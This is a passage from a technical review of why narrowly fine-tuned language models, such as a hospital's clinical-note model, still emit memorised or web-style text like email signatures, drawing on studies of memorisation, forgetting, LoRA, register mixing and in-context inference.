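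The COVID-19 model produced text that a reader could easily take for web boilerplate, such as a statement about authors' rights from BMJ, a medical publisher. This statement occurs 588 times in the fine-tuning articles, so the model had many chances to learn it there. Depending on the sampling method, between 43 and 72 of the model's 10,000 texts copied something verbatim from the fine-tuning corpus, while at most two copied from OpenWebText.

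### Completing known text before and after fine-tuning

A completion test can detect a memorised string that a model almost never produces in free writing, but the tester must already know the string and supply the text that comes before it.

Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, ran such a test on StarCoder2, a family of open code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion weights. They took 1,000 sequences of 300 tokens from the Java code in its pre-training data, where each sequence occurred more than three times. The model received up to 250 tokens of a sequence and had to produce the last 50 exactly, with greedy decoding. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 other Java files and repeated the test after each epoch (a full pass through the files). The table shows the share of sequences each model completed after a 100-token prompt.

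| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 38.9% | 8.7% | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| 7 billion weights | 39.5% | 1.5% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| 15 billion weights | 45.5% | 14.5% | 14.3% | 15.5% |

Nearly all of the drop in completed sequences came in the first epoch. The 7-billion-parameter model regained about a quarter of what it had lost over the next two epochs. After three epochs, the models completed between a quarter and a third as many sequences as before fine-tuning. They completed more when given longer prompts. With 250-token prompts, the largest model completed 54.9% of sequences before fine-tuning and 23.5% after.

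Memorised text can therefore remain retrievable when it has almost disappeared from a model's free writing, although the two results come from very different models and data. Cooper points out that fine-tuning can also make memorised pre-training text easier to retrieve.

Two of the researchers sorted the sequences by type. After fine-tuning, the smallest model completed 8 of 124 licence texts, down from 85. It completed 31 of 164 data listings, such as dictionaries, down from 124, and 53 of 388 sequences of ordinary program logic, down from 115. Licences are a form of boilerplate, so the first result suggests that fine-tuning may help remove boilerplate.

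But the fine-tuning files had their own licences, strong copyleft ones of a type that StarCoder2's developers had excluded from pre-training. The fine-tuned model completed 185 of 284 licence passages from these files, so it may have been writing the new licences where it used to write the old ones. The hospital's notes contain no contact blocks, so they would give the model no replacement for a web signature. Salerno and colleagues also saw names, email addresses and GitHub links among the memorised samples, but do not give separate before-and-after figures for these.

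*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, from January 2026, is closer in subject to the hospital example. It describes models fine-tuned on private German medical records from a hospital in Munich. The larger dataset has 26,306 discharge summaries from 1996 to 2014, and the models learned to write each patient's follow-up plan. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, trained with LoRA at rank 8 on top of a compressed copy of the base model.

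The test gave a model the 50 tokens that preceded a personal detail in a record and checked whether the model's next 25 tokens contained that detail. A second version also supplied the detail's first character. The table shows the number of correct completions.

| Detail | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Base model, first character given | Fine-tuned model, first character given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
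| Names | 1 | 1 | 25 | 91 |
| Dates | 1,339 | 1,342 | 1,460 | 1,606 |
| Postal codes | 775 | 30 | 591 | 0 |
| Addresses | 33 | 2 | 37 | 12 |

The records were private, so the base model's correct answers were almost certainly guesses. Its 775 correct postal codes included only 19 different codes, which suggests that it often wrote a common local code where a postal code belonged. After fine-tuning, it almost never did this. Overall, the share of details the model completed correctly fell from 0.93% to 0.60%.

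The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can reduce the output of generic structured items such as dates and postal codes, but that the risk for names persists. The figures for discharge summaries support this for postal codes but not for dates, whose output did not fall in either version of the test.

The evidence on names is also thin. Without the extra character, the model got one name right before fine-tuning and one after. The rise from 25 to 91 comes from a single training run, and the number of different names was 15 both before and after. In four other runs that differed only in their random seed, the count was between 29 and 36. In other models tested without the hint, the number of correct names fell from 13 to 8 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 51 to 40 in Gemma 3 12B, but rose from 12 to 19 in Gemma 3 4B. Leakage of names persisted in the sense that fine-tuning did not reliably reduce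 it.

The drop in postal codes may be partly due to how the researchers prepared the data. They replaced personal details in the follow-up plans with placeholders, and the fine-tuned model wrote 4,507 placeholder tokens in the test, compared with 1,788 for the base model. It had probably learned to write a placeholder in some places where the base model would have written a postal code. If a hospital deleted such details instead, its model would not learn this substitution.

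Results from a smaller dataset of 2,553 pathology reports give a hint about learned formats. The researchers counted every output that matched a detail of the same type anywhere in the dataset, even in a different report. Total matches fell from 265 to 130 after fine-tuning, and name matches fell from 196 to 81. They think the base model used patterns from pre-training to generate plausible names and serial numbers, some of which happened to match, and that fine-tuning confined it to a clinical style. Matches for contact details rose from 7 to 10, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

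If that explanation is right, fine-tuning can suppress invented details as well as memorised ones. However, the measurement is indirect, because it detects an invented detail only when that detail happens to match a real one in the reports. It also covers details that belong in pathology reports, such as names and serial numbers, whereas artefacts are by definition foreign to them.

### How often artefacts occur

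No published study appears to have counted signatures, links or sign-up notices in the output of a narrowly fine-tuned model from 2025 or 2026. The work on German records includes the 2025 models Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, but it tests them on details from the records. So the best frequency estimate for free writing still comes from the smallest GPT-2.

The estimated rate of long verbatim passages is low, since the patent model produced none in 30,000 texts. If an event never occurs in $n$ independent trials, its true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, or here fewer than one text in 10,000. This limit applies only to passages that Lee and colleagues' method would have caught, and only when the model starts from the end-of-text token.

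Borkar's examples are consistent with this. Phone numbers and tracking numbers have fewer than 20 characters, so the larger study would not have counted them as verbatim copies. Borkar also used a bigger model, a different fine-tuning corpus and, for some samples, web prompts. Short web items may be much more common than long ones in fine-tuned models, but neither study measured how often the short ones appear.

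The methods differ in which artefacts they can register at all:

| Artefact | Web search, as in Borkar | 256-character match, as in Lee and colleagues | Completion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newsletter notice of 300 characters, copied exactly | Yes | Yes, if the search retrieves a page that contains it | Only if the tester selected it beforehand |
| A real person's four-line signature | Yes | No | Only if the tester selected it beforehand |
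| An invented signature | No | No | No |

The last row shows the most serious gap. Luo and colleagues obtained email addresses by asking for lists, and almost all of them were invented. If narrowly fine-tuned models behave similarly, most of the signatures they add are invented too, and every method in the table would miss them. A hospital that finds a communications officer's details under one note in 25 has no published rate to compare that with.

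## Why web patterns survive fine-tuning

A plausible explanation of why stray signatures appear at all has four premises:

1. Fine-tuning corrects a model's predictions mainly in contexts like those of the fine-tuning corpus.
2. It moves the weights only a short way from their pre-trained values.
3. Sampling sometimes produces contexts that the corpus never contained.
4. In those contexts, the model predicts much as it did after pre-training.

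Most of the evidence comes from research on forgetting, when a model loses abilities during fine-tuning that it had before. Those researchers treat forgetting as a fault, but a hospital that wants its model to stop producing web signatures would welcome some of it. A training method that causes little forgetting should leave more artefacts behind. This is an inference, because the studies measured losses and test scores and did not count stray text.

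### Where fine-tuning corrects predictions

Fine-tuning computes its loss only on contexts from the fine-tuning corpus. In each one, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's score $z_v$ has a simple form. If the actual next token is $w$,

$$\frac{\partial\,(-\log P(w))}{\partial z_v} = P(v) - \mathbb{1}[v = w]$$

where the last term is 1 for the actual token and 0 for every other. Training therefore raises the score of the actual token and lowers the score of each other token in proportion to its current probability. Suppose that every clinical note stops after the follow-up plan, and that the base model gives "Contact" a 4% chance there. The first adjustments push its score down with a strength of 0.04. Once the chance has fallen to 0.1%, the push is 40 times weaker. A context that never occurs in the notes, such as a plan followed by "Kind regards", produces no push of its own.

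*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* describes experiments in which LoRA changed token predictions mainly in a few places, such as the openings of sentences. The finding fits the first premise only loosely, because it concerns positions in a text rather than kinds of text.

The main difficulty in explaining why web patterns survive fine-tuning is that a model uses the same weights in every context, so an adjustment that improves clinical notes also changes predictions about football reports. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a test on 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion weights. The test compared each model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between layers) with those of its base model on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text, and averaged the difference over the first five tokens. Adding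 this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary prompts made its output resemble the fine-tuning data. For example, with the difference added, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking began a cake recipe when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

Narrow fine-tuning changes how a model processes even unrelated web text, shifting it towards the fine-tuning subject. This shift should make web patterns less likely. But the researchers amplified it as far as they could while keeping the text coherent, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the shift affects ordinary output.

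Other work found large changes without any amplification. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 with LoRA for 200 steps on general instructions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it changed its answers to about a third of the questions. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. The first premise is therefore true of the direct corrections, but not of everything that fine-tuning changes. Side effects could make a signature more or less likely, because nothing in the training data tests for one.

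### How far the weights move

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) used singular value decomposition to compare weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. This method breaks a matrix into directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix scales its input along each. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions in Llama 2 7B still closely matched the pre-trained ones. LoRA often added what the researchers call intruder dimensions, strong directions that matched none of the pre-trained ones.

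Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, likewise found that full fine-tuning on Python code barely changed the strengths of the directions in the model's weight matrices. They also note that adding a little random noise to a matrix has a similarly small effect on these strengths. The measure is therefore not very informative about behaviour.

A small change in the weights also does not imply a small change in what the model writes. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, tracked how far the weights moved in many training runs, using three absolute and relative measures of distance. None clearly separated the runs that forgot catastrophically from the ones that forgot little. The second premise seems to be true of most fine-tuning, but the argument depends much more on how the predictions change.

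### How small chances add up

Joshi and colleagues note that a model generating text predicts from its own earlier output, so its contexts may differ from those it saw in fine-tuning. One unusual token is enough to create a context that no clinical note contains.

The chance of such a token can be very small at each step and still matter over a whole document. Suppose that at every line break the model has a 0.5% chance of switching to web text. The chance of no switch in 40 line breaks is $0.995^{40}$, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one is

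$$1 - 0.995^{40} \approx 18\%$$

Nearly one document in five would contain a switch. The table gives the result for other chances and lengths.

| Chance of a switch at each line break | 10 line breaks | 40 line breaks | 100 line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 33.1% | 63.4% |

If the hospital's notes have 40 line breaks each, about a 0.1% chance of an artefact at each break is enough to produce its rate of one affected note in 25.

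A problem of this size would not be noticeable in the training loss. If the model assigns 0.5% of the probability at a line break to web patterns, the loss for that token rises by about 0.005. With one line break every 15 tokens, the average loss rises by 0.0003, compared with a final loss of about 1.95 for Branwen's poetry model. Removing this remaining probability would therefore barely lower the loss.

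The calculation assumes that the chance of a switch is the same at every line break and does not depend on earlier ones. In practice, the chance varies and is probably highest where a document could plausibly end. The calculation also assumes sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. A lower temperature or a top-p limit would remove many of the switches, so the third premise depends on the sampling settings as much as on the training.

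### What the model does in an unfamiliar context

Chat models offer some of the best evidence that the base model's behaviour persists outside the contexts used in fine-tuning. Developers usually train them on answers inside a fixed conversation layout. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, prompted the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B with only the token that marks the start of a text, as in pre-training, and the model produced text that looked like pre-training data. The first three samples were the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python script.

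Three samples are weak evidence, but the researchers also tested such text in training. They fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and penalised any change in its predictions on text it had generated from the start token. This almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Real text from the pre-training data of another developer's model worked equally well. Because the penalty prevented so much forgetting, the generated text probably resembled the original pre-training data quite closely.

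Borkar's fine-tuned GPT-2 is consistent with this pattern, since the samples containing memorised web items opened with web text. Lee and colleagues' models too started from a single special token, but they almost never copied web text. Perhaps a start token prompts web text from a model that has learned only to answer inside a chat layout, but prompts a patent from a model that has learned to write whole patents.

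A half-finished clinical note is a harder case than either. Even after one stray token, nearly all of the context is still clinical, and fine-tuning has changed how the model continues clinical text. The model might return to the note, write a web signature, or produce something that fits neither. Fine-tuning also damages some of the model's old abilities. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, performance fell mostly on tasks that required writing, such as code or mathematical solutions, while scores on multiple-choice tests stayed fairly stable. The fourth premise is best read as a tendency that is strongest when the context looks like web text.

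### Learning rate and number of steps

If two training runs reach about the same quality on clinical notes, the one with the lower learning rate will usually preserve more of the base model. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on chemistry questions. One setting raised accuracy by 34.6 percentage points and lowered the average score on nine other kinds of task by 1.4. The setting with the best chemistry score raised accuracy by another 2.2 points but lowered the average on the other tasks by another 7.1. In a test of choosing software tools, using a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the score on the new task by about one point, but scores on the old tasks were nine points higher than with the original settings.

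Marek and colleagues also found that lower learning rates reduced forgetting in very small models trained first on English and then on Spanish. The reductions had diminishing returns, and lower rates needed proportionally more steps to reach the same loss. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also reports that low rates preserve features of the base model.

There is at least one exception, reported in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026). After one pass through the training data, Qwen3 14B's score on an instruction-following test fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher of two learning rates, and to 40.5% at a rate five times lower. The model also learned less at the lower rate, solving 28.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems compared with 44.3% at the higher rate. A low learning rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its earlier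 behaviour, particularly if training stops before the model has learned the task.

More steps generally mean more forgetting, but much of it happens early. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) explains this by showing that the forgetting in one step is at most proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the loss on that batch. The loss is highest at the start, when the new text is least familiar. Salerno and colleagues' code models, for example, lost most of their memorised sequences in the first epoch.

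Kalajdzievski measured the later course in more detail, over 260 steps of LoRA training at six ranks. The measure of forgetting, $L_f$, was how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the base model's own choices of next token on Wikipedia text. It rose almost in a straight line as the fine-tuning loss $L_{ft}$ fell:

$$L_f \approx 2.05 - 1.73\,L_{ft}$$

These constants are for general instructions. For recent news articles, they were 3.13 and 1.06. Kalajdzievski's conclusion that stopping early or training fewer weights cannot avoid forgetting at a given level of performance is too pessimistic. Joshi and colleagues found very different amounts of forgetting at similar performance by changing the learning rate and batch size. Kalajdzievski's line describes what happens when only the rank and the number of steps vary.

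### Size and content of the corpus

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran 1,500 full fine-tuning experiments on GPT-2-style models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights. The fine-tuning corpora had 300,000 to 30 million tokens. The hospital's 20,000 notes would fall inside this range, at 8 million tokens if each had 400. The researchers stopped each run when the loss on held-out fine-tuning text was lowest, then measured the loss on pre-training text. This formula predicted it with an average error of about 0.5%:

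$$L_{pt} = L_{pt}^0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

$L_{pt}^0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ the number of fine-tuning tokens, $N$ the number of weights and $p$ the share of pre-training text mixed into the fine-tuning data. The other letters are constants fitted to each subject.

For abstracts from PubMed, the medical database, $\beta$ is 0.45 and $\alpha$ is 0.78. A corpus 100 times as large therefore multiplies the middle term by about eight, and a model ten times as large divides it by six. For the Enron emails, the factors are only 2.4 and 2.9. Web patterns should survive best in a large model fine-tuned on a small corpus. Learning a larger corpus takes more training steps, which move the model further from its starting point. A larger corpus also covers more contexts, so sampled text is less likely to reach a context the corpus doesn't cover.

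Mixing in 1% of pre-training text prevented most of the forgetting. A developer who does this to protect the model's general abilities probably also preserves web patterns such as email signatures, unless someone has cleaned the added text.

The content of the fine-tuning text matters as well as size. Bethune and colleagues found more forgetting when this text differed greatly from the pre-training text, as with mathematics exercises, and less when it was similar, as with Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on blog posts should therefore preserve more web patterns than fine-tuning on computer code.

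These losses are all averages over web text. In the FineWeb sample that Henriksson and colleagues labelled, contact details made up about 1% of lines. The average could therefore be nearly the same whether a model kept its ability to write signatures or lost almost all of it.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Biderman and colleagues made the best-known comparison, using Llama 2 7B. They trained it on code and mathematics, as either raw text or question-answer pairs, and then measured its average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. Higher accuracy means less forgetting.

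| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 0.617 (rank 256) | 0.545 |
| Programming questions and answers | 0.509 (rank 64) | 0.414 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.616 (rank 256) | 0.613 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 0.567 (rank 256) | 0.559 |

LoRA caused much less forgetting than full fine-tuning after training on code, but hardly any less after training on mathematics. In some runs it also learned less, which would explain part of the difference. However, at rank 256 it matched full fine-tuning on the programming questions and still forgot less. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found less forgetting with LoRA in smaller models that reached the same accuracy with both methods.

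Biderman and colleagues generated 50 solutions to each problem in a programming benchmark and counted the distinct ones. Full fine-tuning produced less variety than the base model, and LoRA fell between the two. If LoRA keeps more of the base model's unlikely continuations in general, it should also keep more of the unwanted ones, such as stray web text.

But at high learning rates, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning in Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments, and they traced the forgetting to the intruder dimensions. In one model, shrinking the strongest of these in each matrix to 30% of its size undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Marek and colleagues also found more forgetting with LoRA, in a model with 205 million weights. However, they used the same low learning rate for every method, and Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA works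 best at rates about ten times those of full fine-tuning. A hospital that uses LoRA at ordinary settings will probably retain somewhat more of the base model, but the choice of learning rate could easily reverse that.

### The elasticity result

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general reason why pre-training persists, which they call elasticity. A fine-tuned model, they argue, tends to return to its pre-trained behaviour when someone trains it further. They study alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

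The theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that assigns probability $P$ to a text can encode it in about $-\log_2 P$ bits, so a lower loss means a shorter code. Ji and colleagues represent a dataset as a tree whose branches are possible next tokens, each weighted by how often it occurs. A model of limited size captures only the top layers of the tree. When it learns several datasets together, each branch's weight is averaged across the datasets in proportion to their sizes, so the largest dataset dominates the average.

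They then consider three datasets: a large one for pre-training ($D_1$), a small one for alignment ($D_2$) and an even smaller one for later training ($D_3$). Let $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$, which is very large, and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, which is very small. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are normalised measures of how well the model compresses the first two, the theorem states that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

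where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pre-training data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, later training changes the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker one further.

The theorem only weakly supports the claim that web patterns survive fine-tuning. It assumes that the model learns all the data together, but fine-tuning data comes last and influences the model much more than its size suggests. Branwen's poems made up about 0.3% of the combined text. A model trained on all of that text together would seldom write verse, but the fine-tuned GPT-2 did so routinely. The proof also assumes that branch weights in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which the researchers name as the theory's main limitation.

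The paper's formula and text also disagree about the sign. The formula subtracts the compressed length from a constant, so a higher $\gamma$ means better compression, but the text treats a higher value as worse. Taken literally, the theorem implies that the fit to both datasets improves as $D_3$ grows. It supports the claim that the two fits change at different speeds, but the evidence for the direction of change has to come from the experiments.

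Ji and colleagues first tested what they call resistance. They fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the training. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and vice versa. Training loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when the later copy was trained on the earlier copy's answers. Some gaps were substantial (0.167 against 0.235) and others negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The earlier copies' answers may simply be easier to predict, and the later copies had already passed through the earlier state, so the lower loss may not mean that models tend to return to it.

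In the second set of experiments, which concerns rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews wrote more positive text at first, but their positivity fell faster once the negative training began. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the models nearing their pre-trained behaviour. They found the same pattern with safe and unsafe answers, and when they trained on negative reviews before positive ones. The early drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pre-training.

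Rebound requires a second round of training in the opposite direction. The hospital fine-tunes its model once and then samples from it, so the model does not rebound. Ji and colleagues scored sentiment and safety, and did not look for signatures, links or other web text in the output of a model without further training. Their results are more relevant to a hospital that later fine-tunes the same model for another purpose.

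Marek and colleagues, whose experiments more closely match a single round of fine-tuning, found the opposite effect of pre-training. When they pre-trained a model of fixed size for longer, it forgot more of its pre-training data during fine-tuning, apparently because it had little spare capacity for new text. Small models with very long pre-training may therefore lose more of their web patterns than the elasticity result suggests.

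## Why outputs mix registers

A fine-tuned model can still write an email signature because web patterns survive fine-tuning, but putting one under a clinical note needs a further explanation. The usual explanation is that a language model continues a text according to the kind of document the text resembles, and a few words can change that resemblance partway through.

### Registers on the web

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) follows the linguist Douglas Biber in describing a register's situation of use by factors such as a text's purpose, its audience and whether it is spoken or written. Each situation makes some grammatical features more frequent and others rarer. Biber counted 67 such features in texts from 23 registers and found that they varied together along six dimensions, one of which separates narrative from non-narrative writing.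 Because a clinical note records a patient's condition for colleagues and an email signature gives a correspondent a way to reply, the two differ in form as well as content.

Corpus linguists have also sorted web pages by register. The table combines token counts and page shares for English. The token counts are from Myntti and colleagues, who used labels that a program had already assigned to HPLT, a large corpus built from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. *Beyond the English Web* (Repo, Skantsi and colleagues, 2021) reports the page shares for CORE, a collection of 48,452 pages labelled by hand.

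| Register | Examples | Tokens in HPLT (billions) | Share of CORE pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 | 19.2% |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 | 36.5% |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements | 421 | 2.8% |
| Opinion | Reviews, sermons | 416 | 16.2% |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 314 | 6.8% |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 306 | Not a class |
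| How-to and instructions | Recipes | 100 | 3.1% |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 | 1.2% |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 | 1.3% |

None of the nine classes covers correspondence. Each label applies to a whole page, so a signature counts towards the register of the page it appears on, such as a forum thread or a company's website.

Another 11.7% of the CORE pages are hybrids, which have more than one register label. A base model therefore learns from many documents that combine registers. If it moves from a travel story to a hotel advertisement, it may be imitating a common type of page. This shift is a fault only when the task calls for a single register, as writing a clinical note does.

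### Inferring the kind of document

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) set out to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. They assume that every training document comes about in two steps. Something first fixes a hidden concept $\theta$, which can stand for the type of document, and the tokens then follow the patterns of that concept. The best possible prediction of the next token is an average over the concepts:

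$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_\theta P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid \text{text})$$

By Bayes' rule, the weight of each concept is proportional to how common it is and how well it fits the text so far:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{text}) \propto P(\text{text} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

A model that predicts web text well should behave as if it were estimating what kind of page the text comes from. This estimate would result from training to predict the next token, not from explicit programming.

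Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, enough examples in a prompt will single out the right concept. A list of unrelated examples looks unlike any training document, but the result still holds if each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. They then trained small models on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one concept, which suggests that models learn to infer the type of document because their training data contain several types.

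For simplicity, the theory assumes that each artificial document keeps one concept throughout, so it doesn't account for hybrid pages. It also assumes that the prompt's concept appeared in training, and the small models failed on new concepts. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, even though their order carries little information about the concept.

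Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) challenged the Bayesian account in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* If a Bayesian predictor generates more data itself and then predicts again, its predictions should stay the same on average, because its own output contains no new information. They tested this on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, for example by supplying 50 coin flips and letting the model continue. Most models passed after generating 25 more flips, but deviations were more frequent after 100. On short patient records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated.

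These results rule out exact Bayesian inference in the models tested. But the experiment used coin flips, whose order carries no information, so it provides little evidence about how models respond to signs of register in documents, where sentence order is informative. The account is still useful as a rough description, but its probabilities are not reliable.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, show how well a rough description can work. They gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of some persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely it was to give the next answer in character. They modelled the odds, which are the probability that the persona applies divided by the probability that it does not:

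$$\log(\text{odds}) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

Here $b$ represents the odds before any examples, $N$ is the number of examples and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less than the one before. The last term describes steering, in which the researchers add a fixed vector with strength $m$ to the model's internal activations. The remaining letters are fitted constants. The formula predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98. Behaviour changed slowly at first and then abruptly, usually when the odds were about even.

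### An example with odds

Suppose a text can belong only to the lyrical register or to interactive discussion, with starting odds of 20 to 314, the ratio of their HPLT token counts. Each clue in the text multiplies these odds by how many times as likely it is in lyrical text as in discussion. The multipliers used here are invented for illustration.

| Model and text so far | Odds of verse to discussion | Probability of verse |
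|---|---|---|
| Base model, no text | 20 : 314 | 6% |
| Base model, one line that is ten times likelier in verse | 200 : 314 | 39% |
| Base model, two such lines | 2,000 : 314 | 86% |
| Fine-tuned model, no text | 20,000 : 314 | 98.5% |
| Fine-tuned model, one cue that is 100 times likelier in discussion | 200 : 314 | 39% |

Fine-tuning on poems multiplies the odds for verse by 1,000 in this example, so the model almost always starts in verse. But a poem may end with "Best wishes" and a name alone on the next line, a cue that could be 100 times more likely in a forum post than in a poem. The probability of discussion then rises to 61%, the same as the base model's after a single line of verse.

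Some indirect evidence supports the assumption that fine-tuning multiplies the odds. Narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on unrelated web text. Steering also shifts activations, and in Bigelow and colleagues' formula it multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the prompt contains. The example leaves out that fine-tuning also changes what the model writes within each register.

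The figures depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. If verse were compared with all eight other classes in HPLT, one line that was ten times likelier in verse than in any of them would raise the probability of verse to only about 7%. But lyrical pages are short, averaging 468 words in CORE against 1,079 for discussion pages, so token counts understate how many documents begin as verse. With CORE's page shares as the starting odds, one such line would raise the probability to 66%. The second line should also count for less than the first. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, two lines would multiply the odds by 26 instead of 100, and the probability of verse would reach 62% instead of 86%.

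### Branwen's poetry models

The example fits the behaviour of GPT-2 without fine-tuning, which slipped into prose after a single line of verse. In *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* (2019), Branwen suggested that one line was too little for the model to infer that it should write poetry instead of prose, which is much more common. In the table, the probability of verse after one line is 39%, so the next line is more likely to come from a discussion. With a second line of verse in the prompt, verse becomes more likely.

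Branwen fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the Gutenberg verse in several formats. The plainest format joined the lines of all the books without marking where a poem or book ended. Training took 519,407 steps and 72 hours on a graphics card, though nearly all the improvement came in the first 16 hours. The model wrote verse, but it tended to ramble from one poem into another because the training text had no marked endings.

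Branwen then trained this model further on the same lines with metadata added. Each line began with its book's catalogue number and a vertical bar, as in "1645|When first he won the fairy clime." The number identifies the book whose style the model should continue, and a user can put one in the prompt to request that style. The final loss was about 1.6, down from about 2, but much of the difference comes from the repeated numbers, which are very easy to predict.

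The numbers also make switches visible. In one sample, the first line has the number 11 and every later line has 1322. In another, the number changes from 26 to 16452 after one line. Branwen noticed that after such a change, the later lines did not seem to use the first line's keywords or rhyme with it. He took this as evidence that the model had learned to switch modes, though he acknowledged that a few samples are weak evidence. One sample begins with a bare vertical bar, so some samples may start partway through a prefix, and the first number may not always be meaningful.

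For a third version, Branwen's collaborator Shawn Presser used the line numbers in the original data to guess where one passage ended and another began, then put an end-of-text token between books and a blank line between stanzas. Branwen reports less run-on text and better poems, though he judged this by reading and did not count anything.

Developers have since used metadata in pre-training too. The method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the web address of the source before each document, then leaves the addresses out during the last part of training so that the model also works without them. Adding a suitable address to the prompt can then improve the model's results, much as a book number selects a style in Branwen's model.

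### Why a switch persists

Once the sampling program has produced a line in another register, that line becomes part of the context and makes further text in that register more likely, exactly as if a person had written it.

In the example, the base model has one line of verse, which puts the probability of verse at 39%. Suppose the next line it generates is ten times as likely in discussion as in verse. The probability of verse then falls to 6%, and to 0.6% after another such line. A second line of verse would instead have raised it to 86%. Either way, the text soon settles into one register. In the fine-tuned model, an email address after the lone name could favour discussion by another factor of 100, which would reduce the probability of returning to verse from 39% to 0.6% in one line.

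In an exactly Bayesian model, about 39% of the continuations from that opening would turn out to be verse, however long they were. Each continuation would settle into one register, but the average probability of verse across them would stay the same, so prose would not gradually take over. Falck and colleagues found that real models' predictions can shift on average as the models continue their own output, so long texts may also lean towards one register, though the coin-flip experiments do not show which.

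Context length also matters because GPT-2 can use only a limited number of recent tokens. If the text after a switch is long enough to push the poem out of that range, only fine-tuning still favours verse.

A text can switch back to the fine-tuning style if a strong enough cue appears. Borkar's samples changed from web text to Wikipedia style at headings that are distinctive of the fine-tuning corpus, so one such heading could outweigh much of the web text before it. A signature followed by a copyright line contains no similar cue to return to a clinical note.

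### The start and end of a text

At the start of a text, the model has few tokens from which to infer the register. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues studied this with artificial languages, where they knew the correct answer, in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025). Five two-way choices determined each document's grammar, giving 32 possible grammars. They trained small models with and without labels for these choices, then asked them to complete unlabelled documents. The table shows the share of completions that were grammatical.

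| Tokens in the prompt | Trained without labels | Trained with all five labels |
|---|---|---|
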